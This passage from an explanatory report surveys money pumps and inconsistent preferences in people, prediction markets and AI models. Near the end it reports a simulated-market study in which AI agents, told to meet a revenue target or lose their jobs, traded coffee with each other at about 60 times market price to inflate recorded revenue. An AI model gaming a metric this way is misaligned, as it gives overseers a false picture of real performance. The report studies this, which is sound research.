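In these experiments, the experimenter built the money pump. The experimenter knew the volunteers' choices and prices, could buy and sell every bet, and never missed an opportunity. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to an exploiter, but not how often they would meet one. Loomes and colleagues think such encounters are rare. They write that in ordinary life, people encounter open money pumps mostly in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door.

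The volunteers were also in a good position to learn from their losses. They saw the loss within minutes, remembered it when the next pair of bets came up, and wanted to keep their money. An AI agent may start each task with no memory of the last one, and then it can't learn from a loss unless its developers retrain it or give it a record of what happened. But developers can retrain every copy at once, whereas each volunteer had to learn separately.

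Experiments with ordinary repeated auctions come closer to what most traders face. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had groups of five people sell the same bet five times in a row. In each auction, whoever asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest price. Judging from Braga's figures, reversals among people paid according to their results fell from 29 out of 60 in the first auction to 18 out of 60 in the fifth. The remaining reversals split 10 to 8 between the two directions, about what random mistakes would produce.

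Loomes and colleagues suspected that part of this decline came from the type of auction. People tend to move their own prices towards the last market price, even when it has no bearing on what a bet is worth to them. In Cox and Grether's auctions the market price was always near the bottom of the range, so moving towards it lowered people's prices. The effect should be largest for long shots, because people disagree most about what those are worth. People's prices could then match their choices without anyone having learned to be consistent.

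Loomes and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment with 175 students, in auctions where the middle valuation set the price. One bet offered an 81% chance of £4 and the other a 19% chance of £18. After six rounds of buying and six of selling for each bet, the students chose between the two bets. Comparing this choice with the students' selling prices, the researchers found 59 reversals using first-round prices and 61 using sixth-round prices. With buying prices, the number rose from 49 to 53.

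The same auctions did reduce another inconsistency. At first, people asked for much more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. By the sixth round, this gap had shrunk, and it was no longer statistically significant among the traders whose valuations set the market price. People can learn from an auction not to overpay, because overpaying leaves them with a bet they would rather not have bought at that price. But nothing in the auction compares their price for one bet with their choice between two, so it can't penalise a reversal as such.

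### Card traders

The gap between buying and selling prices is related to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because you own it. The economist John List studied this effect outside the laboratory, among sports card traders. In work published in 2003, he found no significant effect among the most experienced traders, who made at least six trades a month.

However, experienced traders may have been different from the start. Someone who hates parting with their cards probably won't make six trades a month, and may give up trading altogether. List (2011) addressed this in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* with a field experiment that gave people market experience instead of relying on those who had sought it out. He concluded that experience alone can eliminate the gap between buying and selling prices.

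These traders learned without being money-pumped. The endowment effect makes people harder to pump because it makes them reluctant to trade. Someone who would pay at most $5 for a card but wouldn't sell it for less than $10 loses no money by keeping it, but misses the chance to sell it for $8 and buy something they would like more. Such missed gains are common in a busy market, even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone.

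It is less clear that the traders' preferences changed. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, Engelmann and Hollard (2010) distinguish between being unsure which of two things you want and being unsure about the process of trading, and they suspect the second matters more. If so, experience may mainly teach people that trading is safe.

Trading cards for a living does not remove every inconsistency either. Loomes and colleagues cite another of List's studies, from 2002, in which professional card dealers valued a larger bundle below a smaller one that was no better (a "more is less" effect).

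## Measured inconsistency in spending records and prediction markets

Experimenters designed the offers in the laboratory studies, but shop prices change for reasons unrelated to any one customer's preferences. Shopping records therefore give some idea of how often ordinary life exposes an inconsistency and how much it costs.

### When purchases can reveal an inconsistency

Suppose a shopper spends $12 a month on coffee and tea. In January coffee costs $2 an ounce and tea costs $1, and she buys five ounces of coffee and two of tea. In February the prices swap, and she buys two ounces of coffee and five of tea. At January's prices the February basket would have cost only $9, so she seems to prefer the January basket. At February's prices the January basket would have cost $9, so she also seems to prefer the February one. If she always wants more of both drinks, no single utility function fits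 both purchases.

Economists call this a revealed preference test. Each purchase counts as evidence that the shopper prefers what she bought to anything else she could have afforded. Her records fail the test if these preferences form a circle and at least one of the rejected baskets was strictly cheaper. The mathematician Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that records pass exactly when some utility function fits them all. This is a weaker requirement than coherence because it doesn't cover independence, so someone with Allais preferences can pass.

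A shopper's purchases in two different months can contradict each other only if her budgets cross, meaning that each month's budget covers some baskets that the other's doesn't. Suppose prices stay the same and she spends all her money each month, $12 in January and $18 in February. She could have bought her January basket in February, but she couldn't have bought her February basket in January. These two purchases therefore can't reveal any inconsistency, even if her preferences are as inconsistent as the taxi traveller's.

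In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the power of such a test by how often a shopper who chose at random would fail it. In the coffee and tea example, the purchases conflict only if she buys more than four ounces of coffee in January and more than four ounces of tea in February. If she picks a random point on each month's budget line, each has a one-in-three chance, so the power is one in nine. The power is zero when one budget lies inside the other. Power therefore roughly measures how demanding an environment is, and it rises as the shopper faces more budgets that cross.

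### The money pump index

A failed test doesn't show how much the shopper could lose. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure this with the money pump index, which is the share of her spending that an arbitrageur could extract. For a circle of *n* purchases:

money pump index = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

- xₖ is the basket she bought on occasion *k*, and pₖ is the list of prices at the time.
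- pₖ·xₖ is what that basket cost her.
- pₖ·xₖ₊₁ is what the next basket in the circle would have cost at the same prices. After the last basket comes the first.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases. If we treat them as weekly shopping trips, the baskets would have cost:

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 prices | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
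| Week 2 prices | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
| Week 3 prices | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

The shopper bought basket 1 in week 1, basket 2 in week 2 and basket 3 in week 3. An arbitrageur who could shop at either week's prices would buy basket 2 at week 1 prices for $8 and basket 1 at week 2 prices for $7. He would then sell them to her for the $9 and $11 that she was willing to pay, making $5 on sales of $20. Her purchases contain three such circles:

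| Circle | Arbitrageur's profit | Her spending | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | $5 | $20 | 25% |
| Weeks 2 and 3 | $3 | $24 | 12.5% |
| Weeks 1, 2 and 3 | $7 | $35 | 20% |

The average is about 19%. Weeks 1 and 3 don't form a circle by themselves, because in week 1 she couldn't afford basket 3.

### Supermarket records

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city, from June 1991 to June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, partly so that stocking up during a sale wouldn't look like a change of preference. Of the 494 households, 396 (80%) failed the test at least once. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Poorer, older and less educated households had higher scores.

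With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with two, three or four purchases. Kader's method also covers longer ones. It puts the periods in a random order, checks 625 circles read off from that order, and repeats this about 1,200 times per household. The average barely changes, from 6.10% to 6.07%. Half of the inconsistent households score between about 3.5% and 8%, and the highest score is 28%.

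The test had surprisingly low power. When Echenique and colleagues replaced the real purchases with random ones, only three or four of the 494 households failed, compared with 396 when they used the real purchases. They attribute this to the measure, because random behaviour can look very much like rational behaviour. This is probably because someone who spreads their money at random over hundreds of products buys much the same mix every month, so their baskets differ mainly in size. Real households buy a few brands and switch between them. How strictly an environment tests consistency therefore depends partly on the habits of whoever is in it.

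Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur "a fictional character", and it is hard to see how a real one could have collected the 6%. He would have needed to predict what each household would buy. He would also have needed to buy one basket at next month's prices and sell it this month, which is possible only if old prices come back.

The households may have lost some of this money anyway. The shopper in Kader's example could have bought baskets 1 and 2 for $15 instead of $20 by buying them in the opposite order. If she didn't care which came first, she lost $5 to the shop. But she would have needed to know the following week's prices to avoid the loss.

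Even on this reading, the typical loss was small. The median household had two conflicting pairs of periods out of a possible 325. If the two pairs don't overlap and each costs 6%, the household lost about $51 in two years, less than 1% of what it spent on food.

The true figure could be zero. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some customers had coupons. They tested whether errors of this size could explain the inconsistencies, and couldn't rule it out for any of them. Their test is biased towards that result, but about 5% of the inconsistencies became statistically significant only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

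### Consistency and wealth

Groceries are only a small part of what people spend. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) looked for a link between consistency and total household wealth. They recruited 1,182 Dutch adults from a representative online panel and gave each 25 budgets to divide between two accounts. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of its two accounts, each with a 50% chance. The computer also drew the budgets at random, so many of them crossed, making this a much more demanding environment than a supermarket.

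They scored each person by how far all the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. The coffee and tea shopper would score 0.75, because each month she turned down a $9 basket for a $12 one. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices, because someone who puts everything in the same account every time scores a perfect 1, even when the other account offers more points for the money and is just as likely to pay out.

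Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with wealth in 517 households, using the score of whoever managed the household's finances. After adjusting for income, education, occupation and family structure, they found that households with a score one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth. An 18% difference is about €17,000 for a household with the median wealth of €93,000. The estimate changed little when the researchers also adjusted for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live.

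The link between consistency and wealth doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poor. The people in the study had built up their wealth before they took the test, and managing money may have given them practice at such choices. Some other ability could produce both consistent answers and good financial decisions. When Choi and colleagues added a three-question reasoning test, the link became somewhat weaker, and each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth. The estimated link with consistency is also imprecise, and it was no longer significant at the 5% level when they measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms.

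Choi and colleagues treat the score as a sign of general decision-making ability, and their data on what people owned fit this. People with higher scores were more likely to own their homes, which has large tax advantages in the Netherlands, and they kept less of their wealth in checking and savings accounts. A renter who misses a tax break loses money without having circular preferences or being caught in a money pump. The supermarket losses of roughly $25 a year are far too small to explain a gap of thousands of euros.

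### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Prediction markets have real arbitrageurs. On Polymarket, the largest by trading volume, people trade Yes and No tickets on questions such as who will win an election. A Yes ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and a No ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of several candidates must win, their Yes prices should add up to $1. If they add up to less, anyone can make a Dutch book against the market by buying one Yes ticket on each candidate.

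Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage:

- About $10.6 million came from Yes and No tickets on the same question.
- About $29 million came from sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen.
- About $95,000 came from logically connected markets, such as who would win the presidency and by how much.

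The most successful account made $2 million from about 4,000 transactions, and the top ten together made $8.2 million. One trader bought Yes and No on the same question for less than 2 cents each and made almost $59,000 in a single trade.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used stricter criteria for the same twelve months and found only $291,424, less than a hundredth as much. The main difference is what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each account's trades over about an hour. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 40 cents, then buys No at 50 cents half an hour later, after some news comes out. The trader has locked in a 10-cent profit, but the two prices may have added up to $1 at every moment, in which case the profit came from the price moving and nobody had quoted inconsistent odds.

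Gebele and colleagues counted only full sets that a trader bought within ten minutes, or tickets that a trader bought and converted within about ten seconds. They left out pairs of Yes and No tickets on the same question, because Polymarket automatically shows an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents as an offer to sell No at 60 cents. When they checked a week of this data in 2026, they found 20 mismatches in 308 million messages, and all of them looked like technical glitches. This makes much of the $10.6 million doubtful as a measure of inconsistent prices. But their figure misses traders who assembled a set slowly or left out an unlikely candidate, so the true amount is probably between the two figures.

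### How quickly the gaps closed

Price gaps in basketball prediction markets can close within seconds. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, took more than 75 million price snapshots across 173 games. They found only seven usable gaps between the two sides of a single market, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. They could check each price only about every four or five seconds, so they will have missed shorter gaps.

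Gaps between related markets were more common. A team that wins by two points or more has also won the game, so a bet on the larger margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 cases where prices broke this kind of rule, mostly in the last minutes of play. The gaps during games lasted a median of 16 seconds. The median return was about 1%, but in three-quarters of the cases only about 15 shares were available on average, so the profit would have been around 15 cents, which few people would bother to trade for, though a program might.

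Other gaps stay open much longer. Gebele and colleagues measured how long 624 gaps lasted in April and May 2026, in markets with several possible outcomes. More than half stayed open for at least 50 minutes. In almost all the rest, the Yes tickets were too cheap compared with the No tickets, and these gaps lasted a median of 16 seconds.

Part of the explanation is how soon an arbitrageur gets paid. With three candidates, a No ticket on each of the first two always pays the same as $1 plus a Yes ticket on the third. Polymarket lets traders swap the two No tickets for the $1 and the Yes ticket immediately, but it doesn't let them swap back. Gebele and colleagues found 36 profitable gaps in the direction that traders could convert and 2,098 in the other direction. Without conversion, an arbitrageur has to buy a Yes ticket on every candidate and wait for the result. If those tickets cost 98 cents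 in total and the election is a year away, the return is about 2%, and a savings account might pay more.

Price gaps between rival platforms can be even harder to close. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) finds persistent price differences between Polymarket and Kalshi during the 2024 American presidential election, partly because they settled bets under different rules. Prices within a single platform weren't always consistent either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a finding by Clinton and Huang that on 62 of the 65 days before the election, the Harris and Trump prices did not add up to $1 on at least one major platform.

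Competition seems to have reduced profits where traders can convert their tickets immediately. According to Gebele and colleagues, the median profit from a conversion fell from about $1 in the period up to July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026. Ten accounts made about three-quarters of the total profit.

### Who paid

Saguillo and colleagues don't identify who was on the losing side of these trades. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Akey, Grégoire and colleagues study gains and losses of every kind across 588 million Polymarket trades. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly named a price and waited for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever price was available.

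Most of these losses probably have little to do with inconsistency. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers about a day of trading in bets on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Traders who regularly posted prices made $45,300, and ordinary customers lost $66,700. Over 90% of that profit came from holding the winning side when the bets settled, which suggests that these traders forecast better than their customers. A customer with perfectly consistent beliefs could have lost the same money, as Bales argued about exploitation in general.

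Even in a true arbitrage, the traders who lose money to the arbitrageur may each be consistent. Suppose Ann thinks Smith has a 60% chance of winning a two-candidate election, and Bob thinks Jones has a 50% chance. Ann offers 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Smith wins, and Bob offers 50 cents for the same kind of ticket on Jones. An arbitrageur who sells to both collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whoever wins. Together, Ann and Bob are certain to lose 10 cents, but neither has accepted a sure loss, because each makes money if their own candidate wins.

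## Tests of consistency in current AI models

Ann and Bob lost 10 cents between them because they set their prices separately. A single AI model can lose money in the same way, because it may answer one user's question about Smith and another's about Jones in separate conversations, without being able to see either conversation from the other. Researchers have measured how consistent such answers are and how much a bettor who had all of them could win.

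### Betting against forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar put 365,100 questions about stock returns to 15 language models. They picked 100 pairs of a stock and a date in the second half of 2025, showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges, from a big fall to a big rise. Alone or combined, these ranges give 14 events, such as a small fall or a rise of any size. Each question went to a fresh session, to imitate users who ask about different things without seeing each other's answers.

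The average arbitrage profit, or guaranteed profit per unit staked, ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A bettor who spread 1,000 one-dollar tickets over each stock-day's events would be guaranteed about $2 per stock-day against GPT-OSS-120B and $199 against Mistral. Making Mistral's answers coherent would require changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average.

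Even GPT-OSS-120B was measurably inconsistent. The guaranteed profit against it was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in the arbitrage profit a bettor could make from them, which varied by a factor of about a hundred. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the large differences in arbitrage profit.

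### Linked questions, asked apart or together

Adding logically linked events increased the profit a bettor could guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks and asked about each separately. They then added 16 questions about both, such as the chance that one would fall slightly while the other rose slightly. The extra questions raised the guaranteed profit by an average of 0.0024, which is more than the average profit for a single stock. Part of this rise could come from having more bets to choose from. But when they compared sets of eight events, closer connections alone added about 0.001 when the events linked two stocks and about 0.002 when they linked two days.

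By contrast, when a single query asked for all 14 probabilities, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, roughly what rounding could produce. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same query also helped, but pairing loosely related events made the answers less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give consistent probabilities for these events when the connected questions are asked together. Most of its inconsistency came from answering them separately.

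A bettor's profit thus depends on how the model makes its offers as well as on what it offers. If the model posted prices for all 14 events at once, a bettor could win almost nothing from it. If it quoted the same prices one at a time in separate conversations, a bettor could win more, and could open as many conversations as the model's operator allowed. The operator could reduce the risk by giving the model a record of its earlier quotes, which would be easy for 14 events but much harder for thousands of connected ones.

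*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that a system built to predict the next word is guaranteed to give incoherent probabilities and intransitive choices, and is therefore always vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish how much anyone could gain by exploiting the system. Betting against an inconsistency as small as the one in GPT-OSS-120B's joint answers would rarely be worth the effort.

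Randomness explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's errors. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the same questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time, and averaging the five made the forecasts only slightly more consistent. An exploiter can therefore find an error once and bet against it repeatedly.

### Coffee and phone batteries

An exploiter can also make the errors bigger. Andrews and Sarkar inserted a short personal note before each question, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less consistent, and the worst raised the arbitrage profit roughly tenfold. The biggest increases came from a note that the user was "feeling really optimistic" and a note that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

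This may happen because a number like 70% pulls every answer towards it. Suppose a model would otherwise put the chance of a fall at 40% and the chance of a rise at 60%. If the remark moves these answers to 50% and 65%, they add up to 115%, so a bettor can sell the model a ticket on each outcome. Anyone who negotiates with an AI agent in writing can add such remarks for free.

A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more consistent, but a relevant news headline made them much less consistent. Instructions to start from those same past frequencies and then apply judgment also reduced consistency.

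Andrews and Sarkar caution that nobody could trade on these forecasts, so the profits measure inconsistency rather than financial returns. A bettor could collect the money only if the model's operator accepted bets of any size at the model's stated probabilities, and most forecasters don't work that way. A model that uses its forecasts to decide what to buy at market prices is more like Tess, who thought heads and tails each had a 60% chance but could buy tickets on both for $1. The experiments on wording and grouping also used only one model and one kind of question.

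### Checking a few forecasts at a time

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested models on questions from prediction markets and news stories. It used ten logical checks, each on a small group of related questions. One check is that the chances a model gives to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first.

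Checking only a few forecasts at a time can miss inconsistencies that show up only in a larger set. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 40% chance, and exactly one of them must win. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but the three add up to 120%. Andrews and Sarkar's method, which considers all the bets together, would catch this.

The two studies also measure profit differently. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, a bettor can sell it half of a $1 ticket on each for 55 cents in total and pay out 50 cents, so Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market maker whose prices shift as people trade, and on their measure the same answers score about 0.01. They count anything below that as a pass. Their measure also penalizes a given gap more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 100%, where a small difference can greatly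 change the odds.

Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent models forecast better, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. But when they built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to be consistent with each other, its forecasts were no more accurate. It did better on the checks used to adjust it, but not on other checks. Similarly, the volunteers who learned to price long shots lower corrected one inconsistency without becoming consistent in general.

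### Two tests of preferences

Tests of models' preferences have given apparently conflicting results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time. They picked sets of three outcomes at random and calculated how often the preferences formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Among the largest models this happened less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

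In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote stronger and weaker versions of some of the same outcomes. In an invented example, the original gives people the right to hold a march with a week's notice, stronger versions shorten the notice, and weaker ones lengthen it or require a permit. They made 100 "ladders" of seven versions each and compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, swapping the order of the options halfway through.

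Suppose a model prefers a stronger version of a statement to the original, and the original to some other statement. It should then prefer the stronger version to the other statement. If it instead prefers the other statement to the stronger version, its preferences form a circle like the taxi traveller's.

Ajayi and colleagues' main score is strict monotonicity. It is the share of comparisons in which the model never chose a higher version less often than a lower one, all the way up the ladder. These are the results for the models they tested both with and without reasoning, meaning time to work through the problem before answering:

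| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger models didn't always do better, since GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had found that preferences became more consistent as models grew.

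### Why the two tests disagree

The tests differ in the choices they give the models. Mazeika and colleagues' test seldom checks how a model responds when a single outcome gets better or worse, because three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually about quite different things. A ladder checks this at every step. Ajayi and colleagues found that the models usually chose the same option nearly every time, but these choices weren't always consistent with each other across versions.

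A model could therefore rank all 500 outcomes in a perfectly consistent order and still fail on a ladder. Suppose it firmly prefers one of those outcomes to a comparison statement, but firmly prefers the statement to a stronger version of that outcome. Mazeika and colleagues' test would find no circular preferences if the stronger version wasn't among the 500.

The scores also measure different things. To pass on a random set of three, a model must make three choices that fit together, while to pass on a ladder it must get six steps in a row right. If it had a 91.5% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would pass about 59% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's score with reasoning. A 95% chance per step would give about 74%, as for GPT-5.4-Mini. A model can therefore get most individual steps right and still score low. When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose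 directly between two versions from the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time.

Neither score measures how much an exploiter could take. A model that chooses one version over a comparison statement 95% of the time, but the next stronger version only 90% of the time, fails the ladder test. Yet it strongly prefers both versions to the statement, so its preferences don't form a circle that could be exploited. A model that always chose the comparison statement, whatever the version, would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and barely changed its choices as the versions got stronger.

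A cycle rate below 1% can still mean many cycles. With 500 outcomes, there are about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.5% would leave more than 100,000 cycles. A random series of offers would seldom complete one. An exploiter needs only one, but it must involve things that can be traded, such as a pet parrot, and not outcomes that nobody can sell to an AI, such as all AIs having the legal right to own property.

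Ajayi and colleagues' results also suggest that circular preferences are more likely on questions about religion and personal freedom. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on ladders about saving lives and protecting species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training text.

### How pooling hides inconsistency

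Both tests averaged over the order in which the options appeared. This removes a bias towards the first option from the results, but someone making a real offer can choose the order.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models compare violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and pick the worse one in each pair. They repeated this at six levels of severity, with each pair presented in both orders, and treated the two orders separately, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of these sets, a single ranking of the principles fitted the model's majority choice on every pair. Random choices among seven items would fit a ranking in only about one set in 400. However, the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets.

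Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but as the second least serious when the order was reversed. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across its 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For three of these models, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. Each trade depends on the model's response to a particular offer, so a model that looks consistent on average may still be exploitable by a trader who chooses the wording and order of each offer.

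Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found circular preferences that persisted when they kept the wording and the order fixed. In one experiment about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. For all seven models they studied, their statistical test ruled out random error around a single ranking as the explanation.

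They propose that a model behaves as if it contained several consistent rankings and used one of them for each answer. This would produce circles, just as majority votes by Alice, Bob and Carol do. On the car dilemmas, they estimated that Gemma 4 31B had one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five. Wasson and colleagues found less support for this idea, since a mixture of rankings could account for only 13 of their 60 sets.

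If a model switches rankings at random, a trader needs only two goods to exploit it. Suppose the model prefers A to B in 60% of its answers and B to A in the other 40%. A trader who keeps offering to swap whichever good the model has for the other would return it to its original good after about four offers on average, and would collect two fees. The model's unpredictability doesn't protect it as it would in a market where the exploiter has to hold risky assets between trades, because here the trader can repeat a refused offer. This assumes that the fee is too small to affect the choice and that the model doesn't remember its last swap.

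### Choices about money

Models' preferences about money seem more consistent than their moral ones. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models choices between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. They tested sets of three choices in which two implied an answer to the third. Four models gave the implied answer every time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the least consistent, did so 86% of the time. When one investment had a higher expected return and less risk than the other, all 12 models always chose it.

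But these results, too, average out the effect of position. When Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models two identical investments labelled A and B, nine put more than 95% of their probability on one label. They say this has no economic consequence because the model ends up with the same investment either way, which is true if the swap is free. But if the bias were strong enough to outweigh a small fee, a trader could keep selling the model a copy of what it already had, each time under the label it favoured. The dominance scores can't show whether this would work, because they average over both labels.

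Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original pair. The decoy seldom reversed the preference, so a seller could use one mainly to change decisions that were already close.

Models appear even more consistent on budget tests like the one Choi and colleagues gave to Dutch adults. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, on the scale where the Dutch adults averaged 0.881. Andrews points out that this experiment used only two goods at a time and relatively few budgets. A test with more goods and budgets could reveal inconsistencies that this one was unlikely to detect. He also cites a finding that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

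Wasson and colleagues tested models that answered immediately, as did Buchanan and Foster, so both sets of results may overstate the inconsistency of agents that reason first. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that they met these conditions more often when they could think before answering. But reasoning could also make models more responsive to emotional wording. A model told to feel mild fear refused every gamble, however favourable.

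More capable models may not be more consistent about everything. In a 2026 working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's. Since people have Allais preferences and reverse their choices between bets, more human-like preferences could make a model easier to money-pump.

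### Another meaning of incoherence

Anthropic's 2026 "Hot Mess" study also measures the incoherence of AI models, but defines it as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, meaning differences between its answers when it repeats the same task. Critics have objected that this is a different sense of the word. A model that always gives heads 60% and tails 60% has no variance, so it isn't incoherent by this definition, although anyone can make a Dutch book against it. Variance can also occur when each pair of probabilities is coherent, as when a model gives heads 70% and tails 30% on one attempt, then 50% each on the next. The study therefore doesn't measure how easy models are to exploit.

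### Whether anyone has pumped a language model

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language model accepted a series of swaps and ended up with what it started with but less money. The closest is a 2025 chapter by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper about Dutch books and money pumps for language models. Andrews reports that they found models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences to be directly exploitable. But he describes the finding in only one sentence and doesn't specify whether any model made the trades, which matters since a money pump can be constructed on paper from a list of a model's answers.

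A model's stated preferences may not match its behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that all five models it tested gave donation advice that fitted their stated preferences, but that these preferences had no significant effect on how well they did on longer agentic tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a closer match in models' decisions about whether to accept contracts, which were roughly rational given their own estimates of how likely they were to succeed. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently depending on whether they answered freely or in a fixed format.

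A model might also notice the pump while it was running if all the offers came in one conversation, because it could see what it had already paid, much as GPT-OSS-120B could see all 14 questions in a single query. It might then refuse the swap that completed the circle. It might even want to change its preferences. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a test of this, in which experimenters look for circles in a model's choices between resources, then ask the model whether it wants to remove one. To find out whether a model would lose money, an experimenter would have to run the pump both with all the offers in one conversation and with each offer in a new one.

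## AI agents in simulated and live markets

AI agents already buy, sell and negotiate in simulated markets and in a few real ones. Their trades give some idea of which offers agents receive and how they lose money.

### Coffee at $1,000 a kilogram

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. An AI agent ran each firm for 90 simulated days and tried to earn as much as possible. The agents could send each other any message, offer any price and resell anything they bought, so they could look for partners to exploit. The model being tested ran one roaster, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

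Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did best as the tested roaster, earning $15,925 on average, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, losing $210. Much of Sonnet's lead came from paying farmers less. It offered them an average of 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered 2–9% less. The farmers rejected many of Sonnet's offers but then lowered their asking prices, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram while other models paid $5 to $7. Hard bargaining like this works just as well on sellers with consistent preferences, especially when they have only two customers.

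In these runs, no tested agent traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. That changed when Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters to bring in $20,000 of revenue within 30 days or lose their jobs, and that profit was irrelevant. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each firm recorded $30,000 of revenue, and because they had 90 days to pay, neither needed the cash before the run ended.

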